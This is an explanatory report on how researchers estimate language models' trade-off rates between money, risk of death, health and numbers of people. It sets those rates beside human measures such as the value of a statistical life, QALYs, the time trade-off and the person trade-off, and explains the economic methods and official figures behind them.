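# Comparing language models' trade-off rates with human data on the value of life and health

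## What a model's switch point is and which human measures it can be set against

Economists have spent decades measuring the rates at which people trade money against safety, or help for one group of patients against help for another. Large language models now make the same kinds of choices when they advise users or act on their behalf. To compare a model with people, researchers work out how much of one good the model gives up for one unit of another, then set that rate beside a human one. The human figures come mostly from health economics and the analysis of safety regulation. The best known are the value of a statistical life, the quality-adjusted life year, the time trade-off and the person trade-off. These measure different things, so a model's choice may closely match only some of them.

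### From a choice to a rate

Suppose a government can fund a road-safety programme that will prevent five deaths a year on average. An official asks a language model whether to fund it, repeating the question in fresh conversations at costs rising from $5 million a year. At $40 million the model nearly always answers yes, at $60 million it nearly always answers no, and at $50 million the answers split evenly. (These numbers are invented.) A model's **switch point** is the amount of one good at which the model is as likely to choose it as a fixed amount of another. Here, the switch point is $50 million for five deaths prevented. Dividing $50 million by five gives a **trade-off rate**, also called an exchange rate, of $10 million per death prevented.

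Economists call this rate a marginal rate of substitution. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave the same pairs of life stories to a sample of Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to estimate how much income makes up for losing a year of life.

The $10 million figure in the example follows from the model's answers, much as it would from a government's budget, although the model never states it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that a public policy decision that changes both costs and deaths puts an implicit value on the deaths.

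Real answers are noisier than the example, so researchers fit a curve to them. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, had six models decide for a user whether to accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting another 60 minutes for an appointment. They made offers at 100 levels between €0.10 and €1,000, put each one five times, and fitted a logistic regression, which describes the probability of a yes as an S-shaped function of the offer x:

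P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The probability is one half where a + bx = 0, so the switch point is x = −a/b. GPT-4o's switch point for the 60-minute wait was €5.32, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was €11.09. Both models are now old, but *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to five newer ones.

The curve can produce a number even where there is no real switch point. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the six models that Cedro and colleagues tested, refused every sum up to €1,000 for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance. This shows only that its switch point, if it has one, is above €1,000. A study by He and colleagues offered between $1 and $25 for an hour's delay to users from 193 countries, and under one wording of the question Mistral-Large-3 came out at $25 for every country. Because $25 was the highest offer, it can't be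 used as an estimate of the model's switch point. The fit also assumes that a better offer never makes acceptance less likely, but Cedro and colleagues found that some models tended to refuse round sums such as €10 or €100 while accepting both smaller and larger ones.

Experiments on people often rule out such disorder by design. In *I Choose For You* (2026), participants saw a list of paired options and marked the row where they would switch sides. One click filled in all the rows above and below, so each participant had exactly one switch point. A model that sees each offer in a separate conversation has no such constraint and may have no stable preference at all. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) examined 48 combinations of model and trade-off category and found no detectable preference structure in 54.2% of them and meaningful coherence in only 8.3%. Its scenarios concerned AI systems' own situation,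 so the percentages may not carry over to questions about money and lives, but they are still a good reason to look at the raw answers before computing a rate.

A rate can also be estimated from choices in which several features vary at once, rather than by raising a single price. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between hotel rooms that differed in features such as view, floor and price. A choice model then gives each feature a weight. The weight on the view, divided by the weight on price with its sign reversed, is the model's **willingness to pay** for the view, the most money it would give up to obtain it. For several smaller models the weight on price was positive, meaning that a higher price made them more likely to choose a room. The researchers excluded those models because their weights could not give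 a sensible rate.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) recovers a trade-off rate without using money, from decisions about whether to refer a patient as an emergency. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, M how bad it is to miss a real one, and R how bad a needless referral is. Referral is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)R, so the break-even probability is R / (R + M). A model that starts to refer at a probability of 10% thus treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a needless referral. The study collected each model's probability estimates and decisions, then found the single break-even probability that best reproduced the decisions. It also checked how often the decisions matched that threshold, because the ratio of M to R means little if a model doesn't apply a threshold consistently.

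### The value of a statistical life

The human figure that most resembles the $10 million in the road-safety example is the **value of a statistical life (VSL)**. It is a person's willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut:

VSL = willingness to pay / reduction in risk

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the value of a statistical life with what has become the standard example. In it, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Dividing $100 by 1/100,000 gives $10 million. The group as a whole would also pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call that one expected death avoided a statistical life.

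The $100 in this example is a **stated preference**, meaning it comes from answers to a hypothetical question. A **revealed preference** comes from what people actually do, and for the VSL it usually comes from wages. The economist Kip Viscusi found that American workers earn about $1,000 a year more for taking on an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work (Marketplace, *How to value a life, statistically speaking*). Ten thousand such workers together receive $10 million for a risk that is expected to kill one of them, which implies a VSL of about $10 million. The EPA's central value is similar, at $10.7 million in 2022 dollars (EPA, *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates*, 2024).

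A VSL reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not the price of a particular person. In the standard example, each person gives up $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, and nobody pays $10 million to escape certain death. Nor can the answer be scaled up for an individual. Someone who would pay $100 to remove that small risk does not usually have $10 million to avoid certain death, and might well give up everything they own to do so. EPA contrasts its calculation with a mugger's demand of "Your money or your life!" and notes that its regulations typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. The agency has proposed a less misleading name, the value of mortality risk, and a smaller unit, dollars per person for each one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million is $10 in that unit.

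Statistical lives also differ from identified lives. A statistical life belongs to nobody in particular, because no one can tell, before or afterwards, which member of the group would have died. *You're worth it! The economics of life valuation*, by the consultancy Oxera, describes the value of a statistical life as "the value of an individual life, not an individual's life". An identified life is that of a known person in danger. The economist Spencer Banzhaf told Marketplace that when a six-year-old girl falls down a well, nobody works out whether she is worth $10 million or $20 million before getting her out.

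This matters when wording a question for a model. If the prompt describes a named patient who will die without a $10 million treatment, the VSL is the wrong comparison, even though the units match. The road-safety programme is closer, since its five deaths are an average over a whole population. Even then, the model is not paying to protect itself, as the people whose choices produce a VSL are.

### Life years weighted by health

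The VSL puts money on one side of the trade, but health services often need to compare treatments with one another. Some treatments prolong life while others only improve it, and the **quality-adjusted life year (QALY)** is a common unit for both. It is one year of life weighted by health, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. The term dates from the early 1970s, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, and in 1977 researchers first proposed the QALY as a measure of outcomes in cost-effectiveness analysis.

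The number of QALYs is the time spent in each state of health multiplied by that state's weight, added up over all the states. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) quotes this rule from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. A cure at the start of those ten years would raise the weight to 1 and the total to 10, a gain of 3 QALYs.

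One common source of the weights is the **time trade-off**, a survey task that measures how many healthy years a person thinks equal to a longer time in poor health. The interviewer describes a condition and offers a choice between ten years with it, followed by death, and a shorter period in full health. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, for example, interviewers moved the shorter period up and down until the participant could not choose between the two. The final length of the shorter period is a switch point in years. If it is 7, the weight is 7/10 = 0.7.

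*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* gives the algebra behind this. Let H be the value of a year with the condition and F the value of a year in full health. If a person is indifferent between 10 years with the condition and T years in full health, then 10H = TF, so H/F = T/10. This assumes that later years count as much as earlier ones.

Other versions instead ask how much time people would give up for better health. In *Comparing EQ-5D-5L, PROPr, SF-6D and TTO utilities*, respondents imagined ten more years in their current health and named the most they would give up, in six-month steps, to spend the rest in full health. Someone who would give up four years has a weight of (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. Respondents could not rate their health as worse than being dead, so every weight fell between 0 and 1. A model allowed to answer freely might give a weight outside that range.

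### Numbers of people

The **person trade-off** is a survey task in which respondents judge how many people would have to be helped in one way to equal a given number helped in another. The benefits go to other people, whereas in a time trade-off respondents usually give up part of their own life. In *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, respondents imagined dividing a health budget between two programmes for different patients. They knew how much each patient would gain and how many patients the first programme would treat, and had to say how many the second would need to treat for the two to be equally good.

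An answer of this kind also yields a health weight. Suppose a respondent thinks that curing 100 people of a condition is as good as saving 30 people's lives. On the QALY scale, saving a life moves someone from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Curing the condition moves someone from its weight w to 1, a gain of 1 − w. If the two programmes are equal, then

100 × (1 − w) = 30 × 1, so w = 1 − 30/100 = 0.7

This holds only if the people whose lives are saved live in full health, and for as long as the people who are cured. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* used a variant of this task in which one programme prevents 1,000 rapid deaths and the other prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 cases of a lifelong, non-fatal illness. Respondents picked the programme they thought had the greater benefit to the population's health. If 2,000 cases balanced the 1,000 deaths, the same algebra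 would give a weight of 0.5. Each question used one randomly chosen number of cases, so the balance point has to be estimated from many people's answers, just as a model's switch point is estimated from many separate replies.

The person trade-off can also compare patients who differ in ways other than their illness. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* describes its use for patients of different ages, and a variant that changes the size of the benefit instead of the number of patients. For example, a respondent might judge one extra year for a 10-year-old equal to two extra years for a 50-year-old. These tasks are the human measures closest to asking a model which of two groups to save.

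In the examples above, the time trade-off and the person trade-off both gave 0.7 only because the numbers were chosen for convenience. A person might exchange ten years in poor health for seven in good health and still refuse to let 30 strangers die so that 100 others could be cured. *Trading people versus trading time* gave the same participants both tasks, for conditions including paraplegia and moderate leg pain. Its time trade-off was about two imaginary friends, each aged 30 with 50 years to live, so a time trade-off does not always concern the respondent's own life.

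### The measures side by side

The table below has no row for the QALY because it is a unit. The time trade-off and the person trade-off are methods for finding the weights used to calculate QALYs.

| Measure | What it trades | Who gains | Who pays | Risk or certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | Money for a lower chance of dying | The respondent | The respondent | A small change in risk |
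| Time trade-off | Length of life for better health | Usually the respondent | Usually the respondent | Certain |
| Person trade-off | Help for some patients for help for others | One group of other people | The group that goes without | Certain, as numbers of people |
| A model's choice on the road-safety programme | Public money for fewer deaths | Unidentified members of the public | Taxpayers | A risk to each person, an average number for the public |

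The columns for who gains and who pays matter most. A VSL comes from people weighing their own money against their own risk, while in a person trade-off they decide about other people. The model in the road-safety example decides for others, like a person trade-off respondent, but its answer is in dollars per death, like a VSL. Giving the model a different role in the prompt, such as a worker considering a dangerous job, would bring its task closer to a VSL.

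Converting every figure into the same unit does not remove the mismatch. Dividing a VSL by the years a person has left gives a value per life year, but this assumes that each year is worth the same, and EPA does not recommend the method. The agency also says that the economics of mortality risk has not yet fully incorporated QALYs.

### Why compare at all

Most readers can't judge much from a model's switch point of $50 million for five deaths alone. Comparing it with a human figure at least lets them see whether the rate is ordinary, ten times too high by human standards, or close to zero. Reusens and colleagues use human benchmarks to put a model's trade-offs in "familiar economic terms", and do not treat them as the correct answer. The comparison has practical use because models already advise on such choices. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* includes a deployed triage tool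 in its analysis, and any tool that sorts patients into those who need emergency care and those who can wait applies some rate between missed emergencies and needless referrals, even if its developers never chose one.

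## Human evidence on money against the risk of death

A 1 in 100,000 cut in the risk of dying has no market price, so economists infer what people would pay for one from wages or surveys. Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from either method can be wrong by millions of dollars. Any comparison that uses a VSL as the **human baseline**, the human figure compared with a model's trade-off rate, has the same error.

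### Wage studies

A wage study, or hedonic wage study, starts with data on many workers' pay and on how often people die in jobs like theirs. The researcher fits an equation such as

ln(wage) = a + b × (risk of death) + c × (risk of injury) + d × (other characteristics) + error

The other characteristics usually include education, experience and occupation. The coefficient b is the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more unit of fatal risk, among workers alike in everything else in the equation.

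Suppose the equation counts risk in deaths per 10,000 workers a year, b comes out at 0.02, and average pay is $50,000. (These numbers are invented.) One more death per 10,000 workers then goes with 2% more pay, or $1,000 a year, and

VSL = (0.02 × $50,000) / (1/10,000) = $10 million

A coefficient of 0.03 would have given $15 million, so a small error in b matters a great deal.

The equation can hold constant only what the data record. A roofer's work is more dangerous than a clerk's, but it is also colder and harder on the knees. If employers pay extra for the cold and strain and the equation leaves them out, the VSL comes out too high. It can also come out too low, because people with skills that the data don't record can get better jobs and may use some of that advantage to get a safer one, which makes the extra pay for danger look smaller than it is.

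The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, a chapter of its 2025 review of VSL research, found that estimates averaged $7.6 million where researchers controlled for non-fatal injuries and $6.1 million where they did not (in 2022 dollars, like all the OECD's figures here). One would expect studies that ignore injuries to report higher VSLs, since jobs that kill more people usually injure more people too. The two sets of studies differ in other ways, so injuries may not explain the gap.

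Fatality data are also weak because researchers often give each worker the average death rate of an industry, so an accountant at a mining company may get a miner's risk. EPA (2024) warns that the wage estimates behind its VSL may contain considerable measurement error of this general kind. In the OECD's data, studies that used the US Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a count of workplace deaths, gave an average VSL of $5.3 million, compared with $9.9 million for the other revealed-preference studies.

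Workers also choose their jobs. Someone who doesn't much mind danger is more likely to become a roofer, so the premium that roofers accept may be too small to tempt other people. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* reports that studies of particular trades tend to give higher VSLs than studies of all employed people, although this self-selection alone should make them lower.

A smaller group of studies uses purchases instead of wages. EPA gives smoke detectors and car safety options as examples. Purchases of car safety options show what buyers will pay to lower their risk of dying in a crash.

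### Surveys

In a contingent valuation survey, respondents read about a risk and say whether, or how much, they would pay to reduce it. In a choice experiment, they choose between options that differ in risk, cost and other features. Researchers then calculate the VSL from the weights respondents give to risk and cost, as Reusens and colleagues did in their work on hotel rooms.

Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between reducing their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and by 2 in 100,000. The larger reduction should be worth about twice as much, and so imply about the same VSL, provided both payments are small relative to the respondent's income. Suppose that respondents instead offer $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger. These answers imply VSLs of $10 million and $6 million. The OECD found this pattern in real surveys, with VSLs falling sharply as the risk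 reduction on offer grew.

Researchers can check for the problem with a **scope test**, which tests whether people value more of a good at least as highly as less of it. This test is easy to pass. The respondents in the example would pass because $120 is more than $100, even though their answers yield two very different VSLs.

Estimates also vary with the design of the survey. In the OECD's data, surveys that used a visual aid to explain the risk averaged $5.8 million, against $3.9 million for those without one. Surveys that reported a scope test averaged $6.0 million, against $3.7 million for the rest. The OECD does not know why the more careful surveys gave higher figures.

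The other persistent worry is that the answers are hypothetical. Respondents who say they would pay $100 don't have to pay it, so they might overstate the amount. The evidence is inconsistent. A 2023 review of Canadian research found that VSLs from surveys were about twice as high as those from observed behaviour, whereas EPA (2016), in a review limited to the United States, found higher values from observed behaviour.

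### Publication bias

Both methods are open to publication bias. A study may estimate that workers accept lower pay for more danger, which implies a negative VSL. Researchers may decide that something went wrong and leave the estimate out, which raises the published average. To detect this, statisticians plot each estimate against its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. If no estimates have been left out, the imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides of the precise ones. If more of them fall on the high side, some low estimates have probably been left out.

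The OECD cites an analysis of wage studies in which correction lowers the average VSL by 70–80%, and an analysis of surveys in which correction lowers it by 90%. A cut of 70–80% would reduce a VSL of $10 million to $2–3 million.

The OECD applied no such correction because it considered the method doubtful. The method assumes that an estimate and its standard error are unrelated, and many surveys don't allow negative answers, which makes the plot lopsided even if nobody has suppressed any results. To limit the bias, the OECD included working papers, theses and negative estimates. Other economists have corrected for the bias and still arrived at a high figure. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses a US value of $9.6 million, taken from earlier reviews that had adjusted for publication bias. The size of the bias therefore remains in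 dispute, but it is the strongest reason to think that the usual figures might be far too high.

### The OECD's pooled estimates

The OECD's review is the largest meta-analysis of VSL studies so far. (A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically.) The OECD collected more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries, covering 1970 to 2023. Its main results use only research published from 2009 onwards, which the OECD expected to be better done and closer to people's current preferences. After removing 47 extreme values, it had 2,449 estimates from 156 studies.

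A simple average would give a study that reports 40 estimates 40 times the influence of a study that reports one. It would also ignore the fact that some estimates are much more precise than others. The OECD instead fitted a model with four sources of variation:

observed VSL = overall mean + method effect + study effect + estimate effect + sampling error

The method effect allows wage studies as a group to give higher values than, for example, contingent valuation surveys. The study effect allows the same kind of difference between individual studies, so estimates from one study are not treated as independent. The estimate effect covers differences within a study, such as those between two groups of respondents. Sampling error is taken from each estimate's standard error, which the OECD filled in statistically where a study had not reported one.

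Surveys and observed behaviour gave similar means, at $5.1 million and $5.7 million, but particular methods differed widely. Among studies of behaviour, those based on wages gave $8.4 million and those based on consumer purchases gave $3.5 million. Among surveys, choice experiments gave $6.5 million and contingent valuation gave $4.2 million. The OECD concludes that the particular method can matter more than whether preferences are stated in surveys or revealed by behaviour.

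Its estimates by country group, in millions of 2022 dollars, are below. The last column comes from the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* and its summary.

| Country group | Studies | Mean from the studies (95% interval) | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 156 | 5.5 (3.7–7.2) | 2.7 |
| OECD members | 108 | 7.1 (5.4–8.8) | 7.1 |
| European Union | 36 | 7.6 (6.4–8.9) | 8.4 |
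| United States | 38 | 7.2 (5.4–8.9) | 8.5 |
| Low- and middle-income countries | 43 | 0.9 (0.3–1.5) | About 1 |

The global figure falls by half between the two columns because most VSL studies come from rich countries, while most people live in poorer ones. If a study from Norway and a study from India each count once, the typical person in the sample is far richer than the typical person in the two countries together. The OECD corrects for this by scaling each mean by income:

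recommended VSL = mean from the studies × (GDP per person in the country group / GDP per person in the studies)

GDP per person in the country group is weighted by population, so India counts for much more than Norway. For the world as a whole, the ratio is 2.7/5.5, or about 0.49, so the world's average income is about half the average in the studies, and the recommended VSL is about half the raw mean. This correction doesn't change any respondent's answer. It raises the US figure from $7.2 million to $8.5 million.

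Recommended values also change when the evidence changes. The VSL that the OECD recommended for its members in 2012 comes to $4.6 million in 2022 dollars, after adjusting for inflation and income growth. The new figure of $7.1 million is over 50% higher. The OECD attributes the difference to a new set of studies, the inclusion of observed behaviour and changes in the statistics.

### Moving a VSL between countries

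The scaling above assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%, and the OECD's default value is 1. To carry a VSL from one country to another with elasticity e, an analyst uses

VSL in the new country = VSL in the old country × (income in the new country / income in the old country)^e

Suppose a rich country has an average income of $80,000 and a VSL of $8 million, and a poor one has an average income of $4,000. (These figures are also invented.) The income ratio is 1/20, so with an elasticity of 1, the poor country's VSL is $8 million × 1/20 = $400,000. With an elasticity of 1.5 it is about $89,000, and with 0.5 it is about $1.8 million, so a plausible-looking change in the elasticity can change the estimate twentyfold.

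At $8 million, a person in the rich country would pay $800 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which is 1% of income. At $400,000, a person in the poor country would pay $40, also 1% of income. An elasticity of 1 means that people everywhere give up the same share of their income for the same reduction in risk. With an elasticity of 1.5, the person in the poor country would pay only about $9, or 0.2% of income, perhaps because food and rent leave little to spare.

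Most of the OECD's estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life are at or slightly above 1, within a range of 0.5 to 1.5. Several researchers find that the elasticity depends on income. Viscusi and Masterman put it at 0.5–0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. In *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) used surveys to estimate it at about 1 for poorer countries and 0.55 for richer ones.

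Growth in the value of a statistical life (VSL) over time is harder to explain than differences between countries. When researchers repeated a Chinese survey after 11 years, the VSL had risen 25-fold. Income growth alone could explain that only with an income elasticity of 3, and people may have come to care more about safety.

For an individual country, the OECD recommends starting from the smallest group it belongs to and then testing other elasticities. This gives Tanzania a VSL of about $240,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with 1.5. Luxembourg gets $19.2 million with an elasticity of 1 and $12.1 million with 0.5. The choice of group also changes the estimate, so a country with a GDP per person of $13,485 gets $1.7 million if the analyst treats it as high-income and $1.1 million if not. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost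 Analysis*, note that researchers know much less about the values that people in poorer countries hold, so analysts often use a transferred figure because nobody has collected local evidence.

### The values US agencies use

Official VSLs come from this research, but agencies pick different studies and update them differently. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page with an effective date of 20 March 2026. DOT's value for 2022 is $12.5 million, compared with EPA's $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. EPA's public guidance, updated in January 2026, still lists $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is the same VSL before 16 years of inflation.

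DOT raises its figure each year for both inflation and growth in real incomes, which increased it from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025. EPA updates its central value for inflation only and accounts for income growth separately when it values future benefits.

EPA's evidence is also old. Its VSL is based on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from wages and five from surveys. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. EPA fits a skewed curve to them, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million, and uses the mean as its VSL. The agency acknowledges that the studies may reflect outdated preferences. According to the OECD, EPA proposed $10.3 million in 2013 dollars in a 2016 review, but a scientific advisory board criticised several of the procedures and EPA has kept the older value.

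Neither agency replaced its VSL with a new estimate in 2025 or early 2026, but EPA stopped applying its VSL to some deaths. On 12 January 2026, it released its analysis for a rule on combustion turbines. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that EPA would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. In the analysis, EPA estimated industry's costs at roughly $22.6 million a year but gave no dollar figure for health, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

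EPA says it stopped because its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision, and that it will resume giving dollar figures once its models are good enough. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), an agency spokesperson says that leaving out a dollar figure does not mean giving health no value. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that regulators have always had to work with uncertainty and that EPA has departed from its own guidelines. The change gives no reason to lower the human baseline in a comparison with a model, because EPA questioned its estimates of the benefits of cleaner air and its general guidance still recommends the same VSL.

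### Age, type of risk and compensation

Older people have fewer years left to protect but often have more money to spend on protecting them, so in theory the VSL could rise or fall with age. Many studies find that it rises until middle age and then falls. One analysis of American car purchases, which the OECD cites, found values from $1.9 million to $19.2 million (in 2009 dollars), depending on age. Other studies find a steady decline or no clear pattern.

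The choice of rule can decide the outcome of a policy analysis. Researchers valued US deaths from COVID-19, which were mostly among older people, at an average of $10.63 million each with the same VSL at every age, $8.31 million with a VSL that peaks in middle age, and $4.47 million with a fixed value for each remaining year of life.

Parents tend to put a higher value on their children's safety than on their own, up to 4.66 times higher in one review. In 2012 the OECD recommended setting the VSL for children at 1.5 to 2 times the adult figure. It now recommends one VSL for all ages, because the evidence is too limited and many people consider a lower value for older people unfair.

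The kind of death affects the VSL, but not consistently. EPA lists eight features that affect how people see a risk, such as whether they chose it and whether they can control it, but finds no agreement on how much these change the VSL. Cancer has the clearest effect. In the OECD's analysis, VSLs are about $2 million higher in studies that mention cancer, perhaps because people dread the illness as well as the death. The OECD still recommends no adjustment for cancer because the disease takes too many forms for a single premium. EPA also notes that, in theory, reducing a risk many years away is worth less than reducing an immediate one.

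The value people place on a risk of death can also depend on whether they are asked what they would pay for more safety or what they would demand to accept less. In theory, the two sums should be close for a very small risk, because neither changes a person's wealth much, but survey respondents often demand more than they would pay. The gap widens as the risk grows, because wealth limits what people can pay but not what they can demand, and many would refuse any sum to accept a large risk.

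Economists disagreed on this point when they valued deaths from COVID-19. James Hammitt argued that a standard VSL might overstate the cost, since people facing a large risk can't keep paying at the same rate for each further reduction. Jonathan Colmer argued that the compensation people would demand for so large a risk raises the cost. Tests of language models can measure either payment or compensation. Cedro and colleagues' cash offers measured compensation, while the road-safety example is about payment.

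### How far apart the US estimates lie

The United States has the most evidence, so its estimates show how closely researchers can agree at best. The table gives five of them in millions of 2022 dollars. The third row comes from the economist Spencer Banzhaf, who reviewed earlier US meta-analyses and found a VSL of $8 million in 2019 dollars. This report adjusts his figure and the one from EPA's 2016 review with the US consumer price index, and scales the OECD's interval by the same factor as its mean.

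| Estimate for the United States | Central value | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 8.5 | 6.4–10.5 (95% interval) |
| EPA, current guidance | 10.7 | Standard deviation of 7.2 |
| Banzhaf | 9.2 | 2.7–16.0 (90% interval) |
| DOT | 12.5 | None in the yearly table |
| EPA, 2016 review | 12.9 | Not adopted |

The central values run from about $8.5 million to $13 million, so careful reviewers of overlapping evidence differ by a factor of about 1.5. Including Banzhaf's interval widens the range to about $3 million to $16 million, a factor of nearly six. A model that gives up $10 million to prevent one death among Americans falls within both ranges, and one that gives up $50 million falls well above them. A model that gives up only $2 million is also outside both ranges, unless the largest corrections for publication bias are right.

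## Human evidence on health, life years and numbers of people

The value of a statistical life (VSL) covers only money and the risk of death. It doesn't give a rate for trading off curing an illness against preventing a death, or saving a 20-year-old against saving a 60-year-old. Economists get those rates mainly from surveys, because people rarely face such choices in ordinary life. Time trade-off surveys follow a standard procedure and give fairly stable averages. Person trade-off surveys are closer to the question of whom to save, but their answers vary far more.

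### One time trade-off interview

The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5). A five-digit code gives the level on each dimension in that order, so 11111 is full health, 21111 is slight problems with walking and no other problems, and 55555 is the worst health state. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states.

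Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested an interview for valuing these states. Researchers have since used the interview in more than 30 countries. Each of the 121 participants, in Rotterdam, sat with a trained interviewer and a computer. The interviewer explained the task using the example of life in a wheelchair, and the participant then valued ten states.

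For each state, participants compared two lives that both ended in death after ten years, Life A in full health and Life B with the health problems. Most people preferred Life A at first, so the computer changed its length until the participant couldn't choose between the two. The final length in years, divided by ten, is the state's value for that person. Participants typically took seven steps and a little over a minute for each state.

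Some states seem so bad that a participant would rather die at once than spend ten years in them. The ordinary task can't go below zero, so the interviewer changes it. Life B now begins with ten years in full health, followed by the ten years with health problems, while Life A offers between zero and ten years in full health. If the participant is indifferent when Life A lasts x years, and w is the value of a year in the bad state, then

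x = 10 + 10w, so w = x/10 − 1

Someone who is indifferent at four years would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad years that follow, so they value the state at −0.6. The lowest possible value is −1, because nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years. The formula also assumes that the healthy years at the start don't change how bad the later years seem.

In Rotterdam, mean values ranged from 0.946 for slight trouble with walking to −0.104 for state 53555, which has extreme problems on every dimension except self-care. Participants disagreed widely about 53555. Its median was zero, and answers clustered at 0 (about as bad as death) and −1 (far worse). A few very low answers can also pull the mean below the median. For example, state 11145, with severe pain and extreme anxiety or depression, had a mean of 0.176 and a median of 0.40.

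### From interviews to a national value set

A value set is a table that gives one value for every state. No survey can cover all 3,125, so researchers ask about some and use a regression to predict the rest. In the Chinese survey that Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017) analysed in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, respondents valued 86. The simplest kind of regression subtracts a loss for each problem:

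value = 1 − loss for mobility − loss for self-care − loss for usual activities − loss for pain − loss for anxiety

Suppose slight problems with mobility lower a state's value by 0.05, slight problems with usual activities by 0.04 and moderate pain by 0.12 (these numbers are invented). State 21231 then has a value of 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 − 0.12 = 0.79, even if no participant ever saw it.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) provides the newest British figures. The researchers interviewed 1,200 adults from all four nations between January and September 2023, more than 90% of them by video call. Each participant valued ten health states, out of 102 covered in total. The researchers excluded answers that participants said they would reconsider, then fitted a random effects Tobit model to the rest. The random effects account for the tendency of one person's ten answers to be similar.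 The Tobit model accounts for limits on the scale, such as the floor at −1, where participants might have given lower values if the task had let them.

The worst state, 55555, has a value of −0.567, so each year in it counts as −0.567 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). This corresponds to an average interview answer that 4.33 years in full health are as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state. A cure that gives someone a year of full health instead gains 1.567 QALYs, more than the 1 QALY gained by keeping a healthy person alive for a year. A treatment that keeps someone alive for a year in the worst state, without improving it, lowers total QALYs. The values come from members of the public who imagined the state, so they don't mean that people in it would rather be dead.

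The older British set, based on interviews from 1995 and a three-level version of the questionnaire, gave its worst state a value of −0.594. The new set's highest and lowest values are almost the same, but anxiety, depression and limits on usual activities now lower a value by relatively more. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, cites an analysis in which the new set gives higher values on average and places mild and moderate states closer together.

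That change affects which treatments look worthwhile. Suppose a condition's value rises from 0.6 to 0.7 (these numbers are also invented). Curing it now gains 0.3 QALYs a year instead of 0.4, while keeping someone alive with it gains 0.7 instead of 0.6. OHE therefore expects life-extending treatments to do better, on average, than those that improve quality of life. It also warns that some of the difference may come from the new questionnaire and interview rather than from changed preferences.

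Even careful interviews produce some inconsistent answers. Yang and colleagues found that 44% of 1,296 Chinese respondents valued a better health state below a worse one at least once, although only 74 did so severely and often. Interviewers with more practice got fewer illogical answers. Results are worse without an interviewer. In an earlier online version that Janssen and colleagues describe, respondents typically spent 17 seconds on a state, and many gave a value of zero to states that were clearly not severe.

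### Person trade-offs and priority for the severely ill

A health service that ranks treatments by their cost per QALY assumes that a QALY is worth the same whoever gains it. The Norwegian health economist Erik Nord spent much of the 1990s checking whether the public agrees. In *Social Evaluation of Health Care versus Personal Evaluation of Health States* (Nord, Richardson and Macarounas-Kirchmann, 1992), the check starts from two conditions with values v for the milder one and u for the more severe one. Curing one severe case gains 1 − u and curing one mild case gains 1 − v, so the number of mild cures equal to one severe cure should be

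N = (1 − u) / (1 − v)

Suppose that full health has a value of 1, a severe condition 0.4 and a mild condition 0.8. Curing one person of the severe condition then gains 0.6, as much as curing three people of the mild one, who gain 0.2 each. If people say that it would take 20 mild cures to equal one severe cure, the health values don't represent their views on whom to treat.
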